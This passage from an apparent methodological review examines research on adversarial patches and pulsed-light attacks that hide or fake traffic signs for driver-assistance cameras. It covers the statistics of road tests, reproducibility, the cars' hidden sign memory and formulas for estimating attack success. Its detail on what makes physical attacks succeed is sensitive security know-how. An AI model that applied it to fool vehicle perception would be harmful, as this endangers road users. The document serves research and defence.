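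Three runs are a reasonable way to search for strong effects, which is mostly what Wang and colleagues were doing, but they can't reliably rule out moderate ones. A patch that works on one approach in five will fail all three runs about half the time. If a driver-assistance system failed that often, one approach in five, it would be a serious problem on a public road, where thousands of cars may pass the same sign.

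The evidence for the two successful patches is better than the limit of 37% suggests, because readers can compare them with the other runs on the same car. C2 drove past seven stop signs, including the unaltered one, three times each, and its display stayed blank on six of the 21 runs. Those six were all the runs with the two successful patches. If they had been ordinary misses scattered at random, the chance of their covering all three runs for any two signs would be about 1 in 2,600. Something about those two signs, or about the minutes in which the team tested them, therefore very likely made the display fail.

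If the team made the three runs with each sign one after another, a low sun or a dirty windscreen could spoil all three even if the patch had no effect. Testing the signs in random order would remove this doubt, but the team would have to change the signs after almost every run.

Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.02. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis were true, for example that the patches have no effect. They don't state their null hypothesis, so readers can't tell which of the paper's claims the p-value supports.

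With ten runs per scenario, the test by Ma and colleagues gives tighter limits on the true success rate. If their 97% means 29 successes in 30 runs, the true rate is at least 85%, and if it means 58 in 60, at least 90%. Both calculations treat the scenarios as equivalent, but the average could be high even if one scenario had a much lower rate. A scenario with ten successes in ten runs could still have a true success rate as low as 74%.

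### Thirty combinations but only four cars

Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and patch in the four-car test succeeded. The same kind of calculation would put the true success rate at 20% or less if the combinations were independent, but the combinations are related. All six stop-sign patches for C2 faced the same camera, detection model and rule for showing a sign. If the model happened to be unsure about stop signs, all six would be more likely to work. The patches are also related because each attack method produced several of them, and the team tested them all in the same place and in similar light.

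Both successes occurred on the same car with the same sign, as one would expect if weaknesses are specific to particular cars. The pattern doesn't prove this, because two successes distributed at random over the 30 combinations would share a car and sign 17% of the time.

In the speed limit sign tests, the team made 54 runs with patches across three cars, and none succeeded. If the runs are independent given the car and patch, the average success rate of those patches on those cars is at most about 5%. This result is quite strong, and it holds even if some patches are more effective than others.

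Any conclusion about untested cars rests on a sample of three, not 54. None of the three was vulnerable, so the upper limit on the share of vulnerable models is again 63%. More than half of all models could still be vulnerable to at least one of these speed limit patches. For stop signs, one of two cars was vulnerable. The limits there are about 3% and 97% of models, which is too wide a range to give a useful estimate for the market.

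Even these limits are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the team had picked its cars at random, when a team that borrows and rents cars tests whichever ones it can get.

Testing more car models would help far more than adding runs. Driving 30 different models past one patched sign three times each would take 90 runs, as many as the original test made with patches. If no car failed, the share of models on which that patch works every time would be at most 10%. At the survey's rental rate, 30 cars for one day each would cost about $2,500. Collecting the cars, checking that each recognises the sign and returning them would take much longer than the driving, but a university could do all of it.

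### Does the test cover a third of the market?

Wang and colleagues estimate that the four cars they tested represent at least 33.2% of the US market, but that figure includes the sales of a fifth brand they did not test. In their conference slides, they call the fifth model a "confusing" one, added so that readers can't tell which four they studied. An exact figure would have revealed which model was the decoy, since anyone could have compared it with published sales. But the team could have reported the lowest possible value, about 19%, without identifying the decoy.

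The estimate also includes every car the five brands sold, whether or not it has sign recognition. Carmakers often reserve such functions for more expensive versions, so the true number is probably lower.

However, a result for one car might also hold for other makers' models, because several brands can buy their cameras from the same supplier, as McAfee's work on a Mobileye camera in Teslas illustrates. Counting cars with the same camera and software would give a better estimate of how widely a result applies than counting brands, but outsiders don't have those numbers.

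The 33.2% also covers all the cars tested, but only C2 missed the stop signs. Depending on its brand, C2 represents between 3% and 14% of the market, even if we generously assume that all cars of a brand are alike.

### Repeating the attack

An independent team would need the same patches and the same cars running the same software to check these results, and it would have difficulty getting any of them.

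The four-car test used rebuilt copies of the patches because none of the original teams had published its code. Wang and colleagues' copy of *Seeing isn't Believing* beat the original by 24 percentage points on open models, so it is clearly a different attack and may well be a stronger one.

Ma and colleagues had similar difficulties when they tried to compare their appearing attack with older ones. For *Seeing isn't Believing*, they used finished patterns from the original team and rebuilt the method only to measure how long it takes. For the attack by Jia and colleagues, they tried to follow the paper, but it left out key settings, including the range of transformations. The designer's software keeps resizing, turning and relighting the pattern while it searches for the version that works best from many positions. If a second team has to guess how far the software turned or shrank the pattern,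 it gets a different pattern. Ma and colleagues decided that a fair comparison was impossible and reported only the computing time.

Wang and colleagues had matched the published score for an attack from the same paper almost exactly, after consulting its authors. The two cases are not quite alike, because one involved hiding attacks and the other appearing attacks, but they suggest that a successful reconstruction may depend on private correspondence that other teams can't read.

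The name of an attack also doesn't specify exactly what a car was shown. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, the finished patterns from *Seeing isn't Believing* fooled YOLO v3, the model they were designed on, in 98.6% of scenes, but fooled YOLO v5 in only 0.5%. If one team printed those patterns and another used the same method to make new ones for YOLO v5, both could report testing "the same attack" and get opposite results.

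Publishing the images would solve most of this. Ma and colleagues promise to release their full code and all the images they generated. A second team could then start from the same file, though its printed copy could still differ in size, colour or gloss.

### Finding the same car with the same software

Identifying the cars is harder. Wang and colleagues hid which car gave which result to protect the affected manufacturer. Ma and colleagues removed everything from their photographs that could identify the brand, also for responsible disclosure. This protects drivers and companies while a weakness is unrepaired, but it means that other researchers don't know which car to use to repeat a stop-sign test on C2.

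A second team could rent all five candidate car models. If one of them missed the patched stop sign, the team would have confirmed the result and identified the car the original authors chose not to name. If all five detected the sign, the result would be hard to interpret, because C2 may never have had a real weakness, the new patches may be poor copies, or the manufacturer may have changed the software.

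The last possibility becomes more likely every year. The cars in the four-car test were from model years 2023 and 2024, and dealers now sell 2027 models. A new Sentra is no substitute for a 2023 one. Even a used car of the right year may differ from the one tested, because its software may have been updated and an ordinary owner usually can't go back to an older version. Results can also change between generations of hardware. McAfee's tape trick, for example, worked on a 2016 Tesla but not on a car with a newer camera.

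A failed replication on an updated car can't show that the earlier result was wrong, but it would still be useful to drivers, who want to know whether their cars are vulnerable today. If an old attack still works after several updates, the repeat test provides more information about the system than the first test did.

### What a repeatable report has to record

Researchers can't freeze a manufacturer's software, but they can write down enough for others to know what differed.

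| What to record | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| Make, model, year, equipment version and country of sale | Cars with the same name may have different cameras and sign functions |
| Software version and date of every run | An update can change the result |
| Image file, printed size and material | A rebuilt attack may be a different attack |
| Speed, starting distance and position of the sign | These determine how many images the camera takes, and from where |
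| Light in lux, time of day and weather | "Sunny" covers a wide range |
| Order of the runs and method of clearing the car's memory | A stored sign or a passing condition can affect several runs |
| Every run, including failures and unaltered signs | Readers can calculate limits and look for selective reporting |
| Video of the display and the road | Others can apply their own definition of success |

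General descriptions such as "sunny" are too vague to let others repeat a test. Ma and colleagues tested open models outdoors in "sunny" conditions of about 18,000 lux, while Wang and colleagues drove on sunny afternoons in at least 25,000 lux. For the test on the two commercial cars, Ma and colleagues mention a sunny afternoon but give no light reading or driving speed, so anyone repeating it would have to guess both.

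The four-car test does better on most of these points. It gives the speed, the light range, the number of runs for each combination and the rule for success, and it includes unaltered signs. The main gap is the identity of the cars, which was deliberately left out.

A team that withholds the names of the cars, their software versions and the videos could deposit them with a conference or a university archive, which would publish them once the manufacturer has had time to fix the problem. Any agreement with the companies would have to allow for this from the start. By then, cars on the road might no longer run the tested software, but other researchers could still check the videos and look for a car that never received the update.

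## Why is it so hard to find the cause of a result from outside?

A complete record lets a second team repeat a test, but it doesn't show what caused the result. If a patched stop sign still appears on the dashboard, the detection model may have detected it throughout the approach, or it may have detected it only once, 30 metres away, and another part of the software kept the result. The icon looks the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues identified one hidden mechanism, spatial memorization, purely by watching the displays of their four cars, but they could not explain most of their other results this way.

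### How the team found the hidden memory

In their memory test, the team briefly showed a parked car a sign, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. They made 18 runs for each car and type of sign.

The cars display stop signs and speed limits at different moments, so the team used a separate criterion for each. For stop signs, they checked whether the icon stayed on after the sign was gone and went out only when the car passed the sign's former position. For speed limits, they checked whether the limit still appeared at that position after the sign was gone. C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds, while C1 never remembered it.

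Ordinary tracking can't explain a memory of 60 seconds. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the recommended tracker settings for a system that takes 30 frames a second. The tracker accepts a new object after six frames of steady detection (0.2 seconds) and deletes it after 60 frames without a matching detection (two seconds). It would have dropped the sign long before even the shortest wait was over. A manufacturer could choose a longer limit, but a tracker that kept every lost object for a minute would continue to list vehicles that had already driven away.

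The place where the display changed is even better evidence than the duration. The software seems to record where the sign stood, and probably uses the car's movement to work out when it has passed that point. If the software only kept signs for a long fixed time, C2's stop sign icon would go out when that time was up, wherever the car was, and there would be no reason for a stored speed limit to appear at the sign's old position.

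A simpler rule, such as clearing every sign after a fixed distance, could produce the same displays if the car always started from the same place. Repeating the runs from several distances would settle this. The team also waited no longer than a minute, so the memory may have a time limit they didn't reach.

The experiment worked because the hypothesis made a clear prediction about the display, which was all the team could see. Once the sign was gone, only stored information could make its icon appear on the dashboard. The effect was also slow enough to time by hand. Most other possible causes are harder to test this way.

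### What the memory does not explain

Spatial memorization can't explain the failed attacks on C1, so something else can defeat these attacks too. The C1 failures make up about a fifth of all the runs in which a patch had no effect.

C1 may have a better detection model, but there are simpler explanations, such as a memory too short for the experiment to detect. The shortest wait was 20 seconds, so a car that kept signs in memory for 15 seconds would have looked like a car with no memory. At 5 mph, a car covers about 34 metres in 15 seconds, which is two-thirds of the approach in the attack tests. C1 could therefore have detected the sign once, early on, and remembered it for most of the approach. Waits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds would reveal such a memory, as would timing how long the icon stays on after the sign has gone.

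Testing with the car parked may also have affected the result. A manufacturer might reasonably clear the stop-sign icon once the car has stopped. C2 evidently doesn't work this way, but C1 might, and could still store signs while moving. The team could check by removing the sign while the car is rolling towards it.

The rule for counting successes could also have contributed. Taken literally, it means the attack failed if the stop sign icon lit up for half a second at 30 metres and then went out, even though a driver could easily miss it. Under that rule, one good view of the sign is enough for the attack to count as a failure, whether or not the car has any memory. A video of the dashboard would show whether C1's icon stayed on or only flickered.

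For the other three cars, the memory is a plausible reason for the failed attacks, but the tests don't prove it. If a patch never hid the sign, the car would have displayed the sign with or without a memory. To tell which explanation is right, the team would need to know at which distances the software detected the patched sign.

A tester could use the memory to find out by parking C3 20 metres from a covered, patched speed limit sign, uncovering the sign for one second, covering it again and driving past. If the limit appears, the software must have detected the patched sign from 20 metres. Three runs at each of six distances would take about an hour at the pace of the four-car test. They would show only roughly where the patch works, because a parked car has a steadier view than a moving one. Wang and colleagues report no such runs.

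### Why C2, and why only its stop signs?

Wang and colleagues can only guess why two of the patches worked better on C2 than on open models. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms, or that long development cycles may have kept newer academic designs out of the car. Only stop signs were affected, and they guess that this is because the manufacturer adjusted the accuracy for particular signs to suit road conditions or customers.

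The guess about false alarms is plausible, because a stricter threshold makes a sign easier to hide. A patch that lowers the confidence score to 0.55 would fail against a threshold of 0.5 but work against one of 0.7. A car with a strict threshold should also miss more faded or partly covered stop signs, so a tester could compare C2 with C1 on such signs. But a weak detection model would miss them too, so the tester could find that C2 is less sensitive without learning whether the threshold or the model is the cause.

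The guess about old software fits the results less well. It might explain why a car is vulnerable in general, but C2 displayed the speed limit in all 18 runs with patched signs. The software's age alone can't explain the difference unless the car uses an older model for stop signs than for speed limits.

Separate tuning for each sign would explain the difference, but so might the way the team made the patches. They designed the stop-sign patches on ready-made models trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. For the speed-limit patches, they trained their own models on ARTS, a collection of US traffic signs. Patches designed on the ready-made models may transfer better to the car. The team could test this by designing patches for both signs on one model that recognises both. If C2 still missed only stop signs, the cause would more likely lie in the car.

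Outsiders also can't tell from the successful attacks what type of detector C2 uses. One successful patch was designed on Faster R-CNN and the other on YOLO v5. If C2's detector resembled Faster R-CNN, patches designed on Faster R-CNN should have done best whatever the attack method.

### Why engineers have an easier task

Even people with full access to a driving system can find it hard to trace an error to its source. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), one of the biggest challenges in the field is that different causes can lead to the same outcome. If a car fails to stop and hits another, its perception module may have missed the other car, or a misconfigured control module may have failed to send the braking signal. Debugging tools can have trouble distinguishing these causes if they have little information about the system's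 internal state.

The best current tools look for the single most likely cause, but several causes can act together. The patched signs may be an example. An attack could fail because the detector found the sign in a few frames and the memory then kept it. Either improving the patch or removing the memory might be enough to make the attack work.

Engineers can run the same situation again. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on faults in heavy-vehicle software, describes ROCAS, a tool that repeats a simulated scenario while changing both the software and the physical conditions. The paper's own method works from a recording of the incident and needs no simulation. An outsider can change the physical conditions but not the software, and usually has only a video of the road and dashboard to work from.

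Many faults are possible. The same paper cites a study that sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open driving systems, into 13 root causes. The bugs were in components from perception to control. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file.

Access to intermediate results can narrow the search for a cause considerably. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents an attack in which pulses of light create stripes in the camera image. The researchers could check separately whether the software found the sign and whether it read the sign correctly. The stripes had a negligible effect on finding the sign, so the problem lay in reading it. In a closed car, the researchers would have seen only the final icon, if one appeared.

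### Which causes can an outsider test?

An outsider can sometimes rule out a cause by choosing where to test. Wang and colleagues put up temporary signs on the roof of a parking structure, where no map would show any. When a car displayed a patched sign there, it could not have taken it from a map, so map data can't explain the failed attacks.

The argument is weaker for the two successful attacks. A system might require stronger evidence from the camera where its map shows no stop sign. If so, C2 could have ignored weak detections on the roof that it would have accepted at a real junction. It displayed the unaltered stop sign every time, so the map can't have blocked stop signs completely. To test this, the team would need the road authority's permission to close a junction whose stop sign is on the map.

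Different software versions might explain why C1 and C2 reacted differently, but probably not why some patches worked on C2 and others didn't. The team tested C2 in a little over two hours, so C2 presumably ran the same software throughout.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection model | Feed recorded images directly to the car's model and read its result for each frame | No. Road tests show which patches work, but not why |
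| Decision threshold | Change the threshold and nothing else | No. Fading an ordinary sign until the icon disappears tests the model and the threshold together |
| Camera processing | Save the image that reaches the detection model and compare it with the raw sensor data | No. Changing only the light gives indirect evidence |
| Short-term tracking | Show and hide a sign for periods from a fraction of a second to 20 seconds | Partly. This could work on C1, but the longer memory of C2 to C4 would mask the tracker |
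| Map data | Test the same sign in mapped and unmapped places | Yes, with a suitable site |
| Fusion with other sensors | Cover or disconnect one sensor at a time | Partly. The car may switch off the whole function |
| Sign-specific tuning | Test several signs with patches designed on the same open model, then compare the car's settings for each sign | Only the road test. It can show a difference between signs, but not whether engineers intended it |
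| Software version | Test the same car before and after an update | Yes, if the team catches the update. The result doesn't show what changed |

The detection model and its threshold are the most obvious possible causes of C2's weakness, but an outsider can't separate their effects without extracting the car's firmware or getting help from the manufacturer.

An outsider can still learn which features of a sign matter to a closed model by removing them one at a time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* did this with generated stop signs and an open model. The model still recognised 82% of the images without the text, 69% without the usual colour and 62% without the usual shape. People, by contrast, depended most on the text. The same test on C2 could show which parts of a stop sign it needs, and the team could then check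 whether the successful patches covered them. That would be a useful clue, though it wouldn't reveal how the model works.

### Pulsed light and the camera

An error can also arise before the detection model receives an image. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, studied this in cameras with high dynamic range (HDR), which improves detail in bright and dark areas. Many such cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one image. If a pulsing lamp adds more light to one exposure than to the others, the merged image can be much too dark or too bright.

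The researchers had no access to the separate exposures or the merging software in commercial cameras, so they compared how the cameras reacted when filming the same scene under pulsed light, steady light of the same measured brightness, and light that flashed at random frequencies. A Wyze home security camera switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all 10 trials with pulsed light and in none of the 20 trials with the other two kinds. This is convincing evidence that the timing of the light, not just its brightness, caused the reaction.

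It is less certain that HDR was responsible. The team also tested a camera in its ordinary single-exposure mode. Under pulsed light, 27% to 30% of its frames lost at least half their brightness compared with the other two kinds of light. Only 1% to 6% of its frames lost 80% or more, compared with roughly 25% to 50% on the Wyze camera and an iPhone. So HDR may make the effect worse, but pulsed light can disturb a camera without it.

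Only one of the eight devices in the study was a driver-assistance unit, a comma 3X, which is an add-on that runs openpilot. None was a system fitted by a carmaker. The researchers tested the comma 3X in a parked car with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. The image of a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. But a speed limit sign became brighter in every frame, so this part of the study doesn't show that pulsed light can darken a sign.

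Pulsed light also changed the openpilot display. It normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under pulsed light it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular component, and they could not have identified one from their data. On this unit, they compared pulsed light only with no added light, not with the steady and random light they had used on the other cameras, so ordinary glare could have made the path disappear.

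The camera's readout is another possible cause. The unit's video contained a dark horizontal band. Pulsed light can produce horizontal stripes even without HDR, because common image sensors expose and read an image row by row, as *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

None of this explains the results on the parking roof, where there was no pulsing lamp. The effect also weakens quickly in brighter surroundings. On the iPhone, it shrank from about 60 units of image brightness in darkness to less than 5 at 239 lux, and the four cars drove in more than 25,000 lux. The study did not examine how each car's camera reproduces the colours of printed patches in strong sunlight, which would be more relevant here.

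The lack of access also limited the researchers' test of a defence, a filter that discards an exposure if its brightness doesn't fit. They could not install the filter in a commercial camera, so they tested it on simulated night scenes in their own software. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%, but the corrupted exposure was always the longest of three.

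Researchers could learn more from the comma 3X because openpilot's code is open. They could record openpilot's internal outputs during the same trials to see at which stage the path disappeared, and add trials with steady light to see whether the pulsing mattered. With a carmaker's own system, an outsider could usually make only the steady-light comparison.

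## How can findings from closed cars be used in tests on open models?

Wang and colleagues discovered a hidden mechanism, spatial memorization, by watching car dashboards. They built it into two formulas that use success rates measured on an open model to estimate what a car with such a memory would display. A researcher needs only a printed sign, a camera and a computer to use them. But the estimate depends heavily on how long a car must see a sign before remembering it, and manufacturers don't publish that value.

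### From single frames to a whole approach

Tests on open models usually divide the approach to a sign into segments, for example of five metres each, and calculate for each segment the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. The reported success rate is the average of these shares.

This average can be badly misleading for a car that remembers signs. Suppose an approach has two segments, and an attack always fails in one and always succeeds in the other, so its average success rate is 50%. If it is a hiding attack, its actual success rate is 0%, because the car detects the sign in the segment where the attack fails, then stores and displays it. If it is an appearing attack, its actual success rate is 100%, because the car detects and stores the false sign in the segment where the attack succeeds.

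The two formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, extend this reasoning to any number of segments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| d | Distance from which the model detects an unaltered sign | 30 m |
| n | Number of measured segments | 6 |
| f₁ to fₙ | Share of frames in each segment in which the attack succeeds | 10% to 100% |
| v | Speed of the car | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |
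| t | Minimum time the car needs to memorize a sign it detects | Unknown |
| m | Number of times the car could memorize the sign on its approach, d/(v × t) | 2.2 if t is one second |

A car moving at speed v travels v × t metres in time t. Wang and colleagues call a stretch of this length a spatial memorization segment. A hiding attack has to succeed in all m segments, because a single failure lets the car store the sign. If the segments are independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them is the product of the chances in each.

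The memorization segments rarely match the measured ones. At 30 mph, with a t of one second, they are 13.4 metres long, and the measured segments are only five. The formula deals with this by counting each measured rate m/n times, which means raising it to that power:

SysHA = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k, where k = m/n = d/(n × v × t)

The exponent k is simply the length of a measured segment divided by the distance the car travels in time t.

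An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every memorization segment. Its chance of failing in a segment is one minus its success rate there, so its overall chance of success is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k

In the two-segment example with k = 1, SysHA is 0 × 1 = 0 and SysAA is 1 − (1 × 0) = 1.

The gap between the success rates of hiding and appearing attacks grows with the number of chances to memorize the sign. If an attack succeeds in half the frames in every segment, two memorization segments give success rates of 25% for hiding and 75% for appearing, while five give 3% and 97%. The gap is largest when the per-frame rate is near 50%. At a per-frame rate of 90%, two segments give 81% and 99%.

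Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that SysAA can never be lower than SysHA when the segment rates are equal. The intuition is that an attack that succeeds everywhere has also succeeded at least once. The result holds only if the car has time to memorize the sign at least once (m ≥ 1). On a shorter approach, the formulas can make hiding the easier attack, which is reasonable because the car hardly has time to store anything.

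### The result depends on a hidden value

The results for RP2, one of the three attacks from the four-car test, depend heavily on t. The table gives the share of frames in which the open detector YOLO v2 missed a stop sign. The published rates for the patched sign are identical to those in the 2023 simulation study by Wang and colleagues, which also measured an unaltered sign.

| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | Sign with RP2 patch missed |
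|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m (filmed from 5 to 4 m) | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15 to 20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20 to 25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 49.6% | 56.8% |

For the same patch filmed on the same day, the estimated chance of fooling a car depends heavily on t. The six rates for the patched sign multiply to 0.65%. At 30 mph and with a t of one second, k is 0.37, and 0.0065 to the power of 0.37 is about 15%, so the patch could fool a car on about one approach in seven. If t is half a second, k doubles and the result falls to about 2%. At a quarter of a second, it is 0.05%.

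Attacks without a weak distance are less sensitive to t. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* never fell below 56.6% in any segment on its own model. The formula gives it 70% when t is one second and 50% when t is half a second.

The table also shows an advantage of SysHA over the average. The average mostly reflects the detector's short range, whereas distant segments where the detector misses everything contribute a factor of 1 to SysHA and don't change the result. The unaltered sign scores exactly 0% on SysHA because the detector always finds it within 10 metres.

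The memory test on the parking roof gives an upper limit for t. Whenever C2, C3 and C4 saw a sign for one second, they stored it, so they need no more than a second, at least when parked in front of an unaltered sign. The team didn't try shorter times.

Tests on other systems suggest that t could be much shorter. In Ben-Gurion University experiments described in *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a road sign flashed on a screen for 0.42 seconds reliably tricked a Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for a Mobileye 630 retrofit unit. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, made a Tesla Model X stop by inserting a stop sign into nine frames (half a second) of an advertisement. *Phantom of the ADAS*, the study behind these demonstrations, describes phantoms that last "a few milliseconds", but the display times it gives for the billboard tests are all above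 100 milliseconds.

These times aren't measurements of t for C2 to C4, because the researchers looked for a reaction to a sign, and a car can react to a sign without remembering it until it has passed the sign. If a car did memorize signs as quickly as the Tesla reacted to them, the RP2 patch would succeed in about 1% of approaches at 30 mph. With the Mobileye unit's time of an eighth of a second, the patch would succeed in fewer than one in a million.

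An outsider could narrow this down by repeating the memory test with shorter display times, from half a second down to a tenth of a second. The sign would have to appear on a screen or behind a shutter, because nobody can cover and uncover a metal sign that fast by hand. The experiment would be cheap and would make every later calculation for those cars more accurate.

### What happens to the earlier attacks?

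Wang and colleagues didn't know t, so they averaged over 20 values, from 0.05 seconds (one frame at 20 frames per second) to one second. They also averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, for a total of 60 combinations per attack. They printed patched stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and measured the segment rates on open models.

The researchers first tested each attack with white-box access to the type of model used in the attack's original paper. They then tried the attacks on six other models: YOLO v8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN.

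| Hiding attack | White-box, by frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, by frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| Average | 63.8% | 19.0% | 39.1% | 12.6% |

With white-box access, the success rates of the three attacks fall from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may not be appropriate to call these attacks effective at the system level. That seems fair for two of them, but an attack that hides a stop sign on 45% of approaches would still be dangerous.

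Averaging over t treats all 20 values as equally likely, which is convenient but has no evidence behind it. Applied directly to RP2, the formula gives an average of about 9% for values above half a second and less than 1% for the rest.

The published results are also higher than those from the formula alone, which gives averages of 4.9% for RP2, 44% for *Seeing isn't Believing* and 1.8% for the attack by Jia and colleagues over the same 60 combinations. The difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues use the ordinary average of the rates when a memorization segment covers several measured ones. This reduces the effect of a single segment with a low rate, and seems to nearly triple the result for the attack by Jia and colleagues.

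The segment rates are not very stable either. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues found that YOLO v3 detected the sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in every frame between 15 and 5 metres. A rate of zero there makes the whole product zero, so SysHA would be 0% instead of 45.1%. The difference may be because the 2023 study used sign images from the original authors, while the later one used a rebuilt attack.

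When a segment's rate is near zero, even a tiny change in it can noticeably change the segment's factor. The 2023 study based each rate on at least 400 frames. If an attack hid the sign in two of 400 frames instead of none, the factor for that segment would rise from 0 to 14% at 30 mph with a t of one second. Researchers who use SysHA should therefore publish the rate for every segment and the number of frames behind it.

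Surprisingly, RP2 and the attack by Jia and colleagues have a higher SysHA on unfamiliar models than on their own, probably because an average over six models can hide large differences between them. The formula gives only about 3% when applied to the average transfer rates, but Wang and colleagues report 12.6% as an average of the results for the individual models. Such a gap would arise if an attack hid the sign from one or two models at nearly all distances and hardly ever hid it from the others. The 12.6% may therefore mean that the attack almost always works on a few systems and almost never on the rest, which would resemble the results on the parking roof. It doesn't show that the attack works on one approach in eight on every car.

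Wang and colleagues note that the drop from 39.1% to 12.6% resembles the low success rate in their road tests, and take this as a sign that memorization may be a major factor. But the calculation covers only stop signs at 25 to 35 mph, while the road tests' 6.67% was measured at 5 mph and includes speed limit signs. The 12.6% and 6.67% could be close for unrelated reasons.

For appearing attacks, the correction goes in the opposite direction. *Seeing isn't Believing* presents both hiding and appearing attacks. With white-box access, the hiding attack seems about three times as effective when measured by frames, but the appearing attack is ahead by the new measures, at 87.6% against 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the lead grows to 64.2% against 12.4%. This is consistent with *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, in which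 false signs appeared in 97% of runs, although that test used a newer attack and other cars.

The choice of measure can also change how useful a design improvement looks. *Seeing isn't Believing* proposed placing a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this to an RP2 poster, the average success by frames rose from less than 70% to more than 80%, but SysAA was already 98.2% with the simpler poster and rose only to 100%.

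### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as the chance that it succeeds in a whole memorization segment, but the two can differ. Suppose t is one second, the camera takes 20 frames in that time, and a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others. If the car needs only one clear frame to store the sign, the patch has a 12% chance of success, because it has to work in all 20 frames. If the car needs to see the sign continuously for the full second, the patch will almost certainly succeed. SysHA is 90% in both cases. The memory test doesn't show which rule a car follows, because an unaltered sign was in view the whole time.

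SysHA and SysAA also estimate what the car displays, which may differ from how it drives. In the 2023 simulation, Wang and colleagues tested a redesigned RP2 patch that focused on the distances from which the car could still brake in time. At 25 mph, the simulated car overran the stop line in all ten runs with the redesigned patch and in none with the original. For the redesigned patch at that speed, SysHA would be only about 50% with a t of one second and 25% with half a second. The detector still found the sign in about 64% of frames between 5 and 4 metres, which is early enough for the dashboard to show an icon but too late for the car to stop.

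Appearing attacks have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues put the false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in front of a simulated car, and the car never stopped for it because, they explain, the software recognised the sign only from close up. SysAA doesn't account for when an attack succeeds, so it would count a late detection as much as an early one. The tiny gain from 98.2% to 100% may therefore understate the value of patterns that work from further away.

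A full simulation can include braking and tracking, but its results also depend on hidden values. At 35 mph with gentle braking, the original patch by Jia and colleagues made the simulated car overrun the line in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of the open driving system Apollo and in 50% with those of Autoware. With harder braking, the car never overran the line with either group of settings. SysHA replaces all of these unknowns with a single one, which makes it easier to use but less complete.

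The formulas also cover only one feature of a closed system, memorization. They can't explain why the patches failed on C1, which showed no such memory, and they leave out the car's detection threshold and any effect of maps or other sensors. They could still be useful for comparing attacks, and in reverse for judging a defence, as long as nobody treats their output as the success rate on a particular car.

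Misclassification attacks would need a different formula. Wang and colleagues suggest that the result would depend on whether the car replaces a stored detection with a later one. If it doesn't, the segment farthest from the sign determines what the car displays. If it does, the nearest segment determines which speed limit appears, while for stop signs the driver might see the right and wrong icons alternate or appear together.

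### Did the slow test make hiding harder?

The low speed on the parking roof gave the cars more chances to detect each sign, and the formula can be used to estimate how much this mattered. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the v in the formula's exponent. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, while at 30 mph it takes less than four. If t is one second, the slow car has six times as many chances to store the sign.

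Suppose a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any given second. At 5 mph, the approach lasts 22.4 seconds, so the patch has a 0.9^22.4, or about 9%, chance of hiding the sign throughout. At 30 mph, the approach lasts 3.7 seconds, and the chance rises to 0.9^3.7, or about 68%. The patch would therefore look like a failure in the parking-roof test even though it would be a serious danger on the road.

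Under the formula, the success rate at 30 mph is the sixth root of the rate at 5 mph. Three failures in three runs, the usual result in the four-car test, rule out a true success rate above 63% at the tested speed. The sixth root of 0.63 is 0.93, so under the formula a patch that failed three times on the roof could still work on up to 93% of approaches at 30 mph. The two patches that fooled C2 should do at least as well on the road as they did on the roof.

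A slow approach helps the attacker in appearing attacks. A false sign with a 10% chance of being accepted each second would succeed on about 91% of approaches at 5 mph but only 32% at 30 mph. Ma and colleagues don't give a speed for the 97% they report, so low speed may have contributed to it.

All of this assumes that each second is an independent trial, which is doubtful at 5 mph. At that speed, a car whose camera takes 20 frames a second moves only 11 centimetres between frames, so consecutive frames are almost identical. If the detector misses a patched sign from 20 metres, it will probably miss it from 19.9 metres too. In the extreme case, distance alone determines whether the patch works, and speed makes no difference as long as the car spends enough time at each distance to memorize the sign. The truth is probably between this extreme and full independence, and the formula also ignores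 motion blur.

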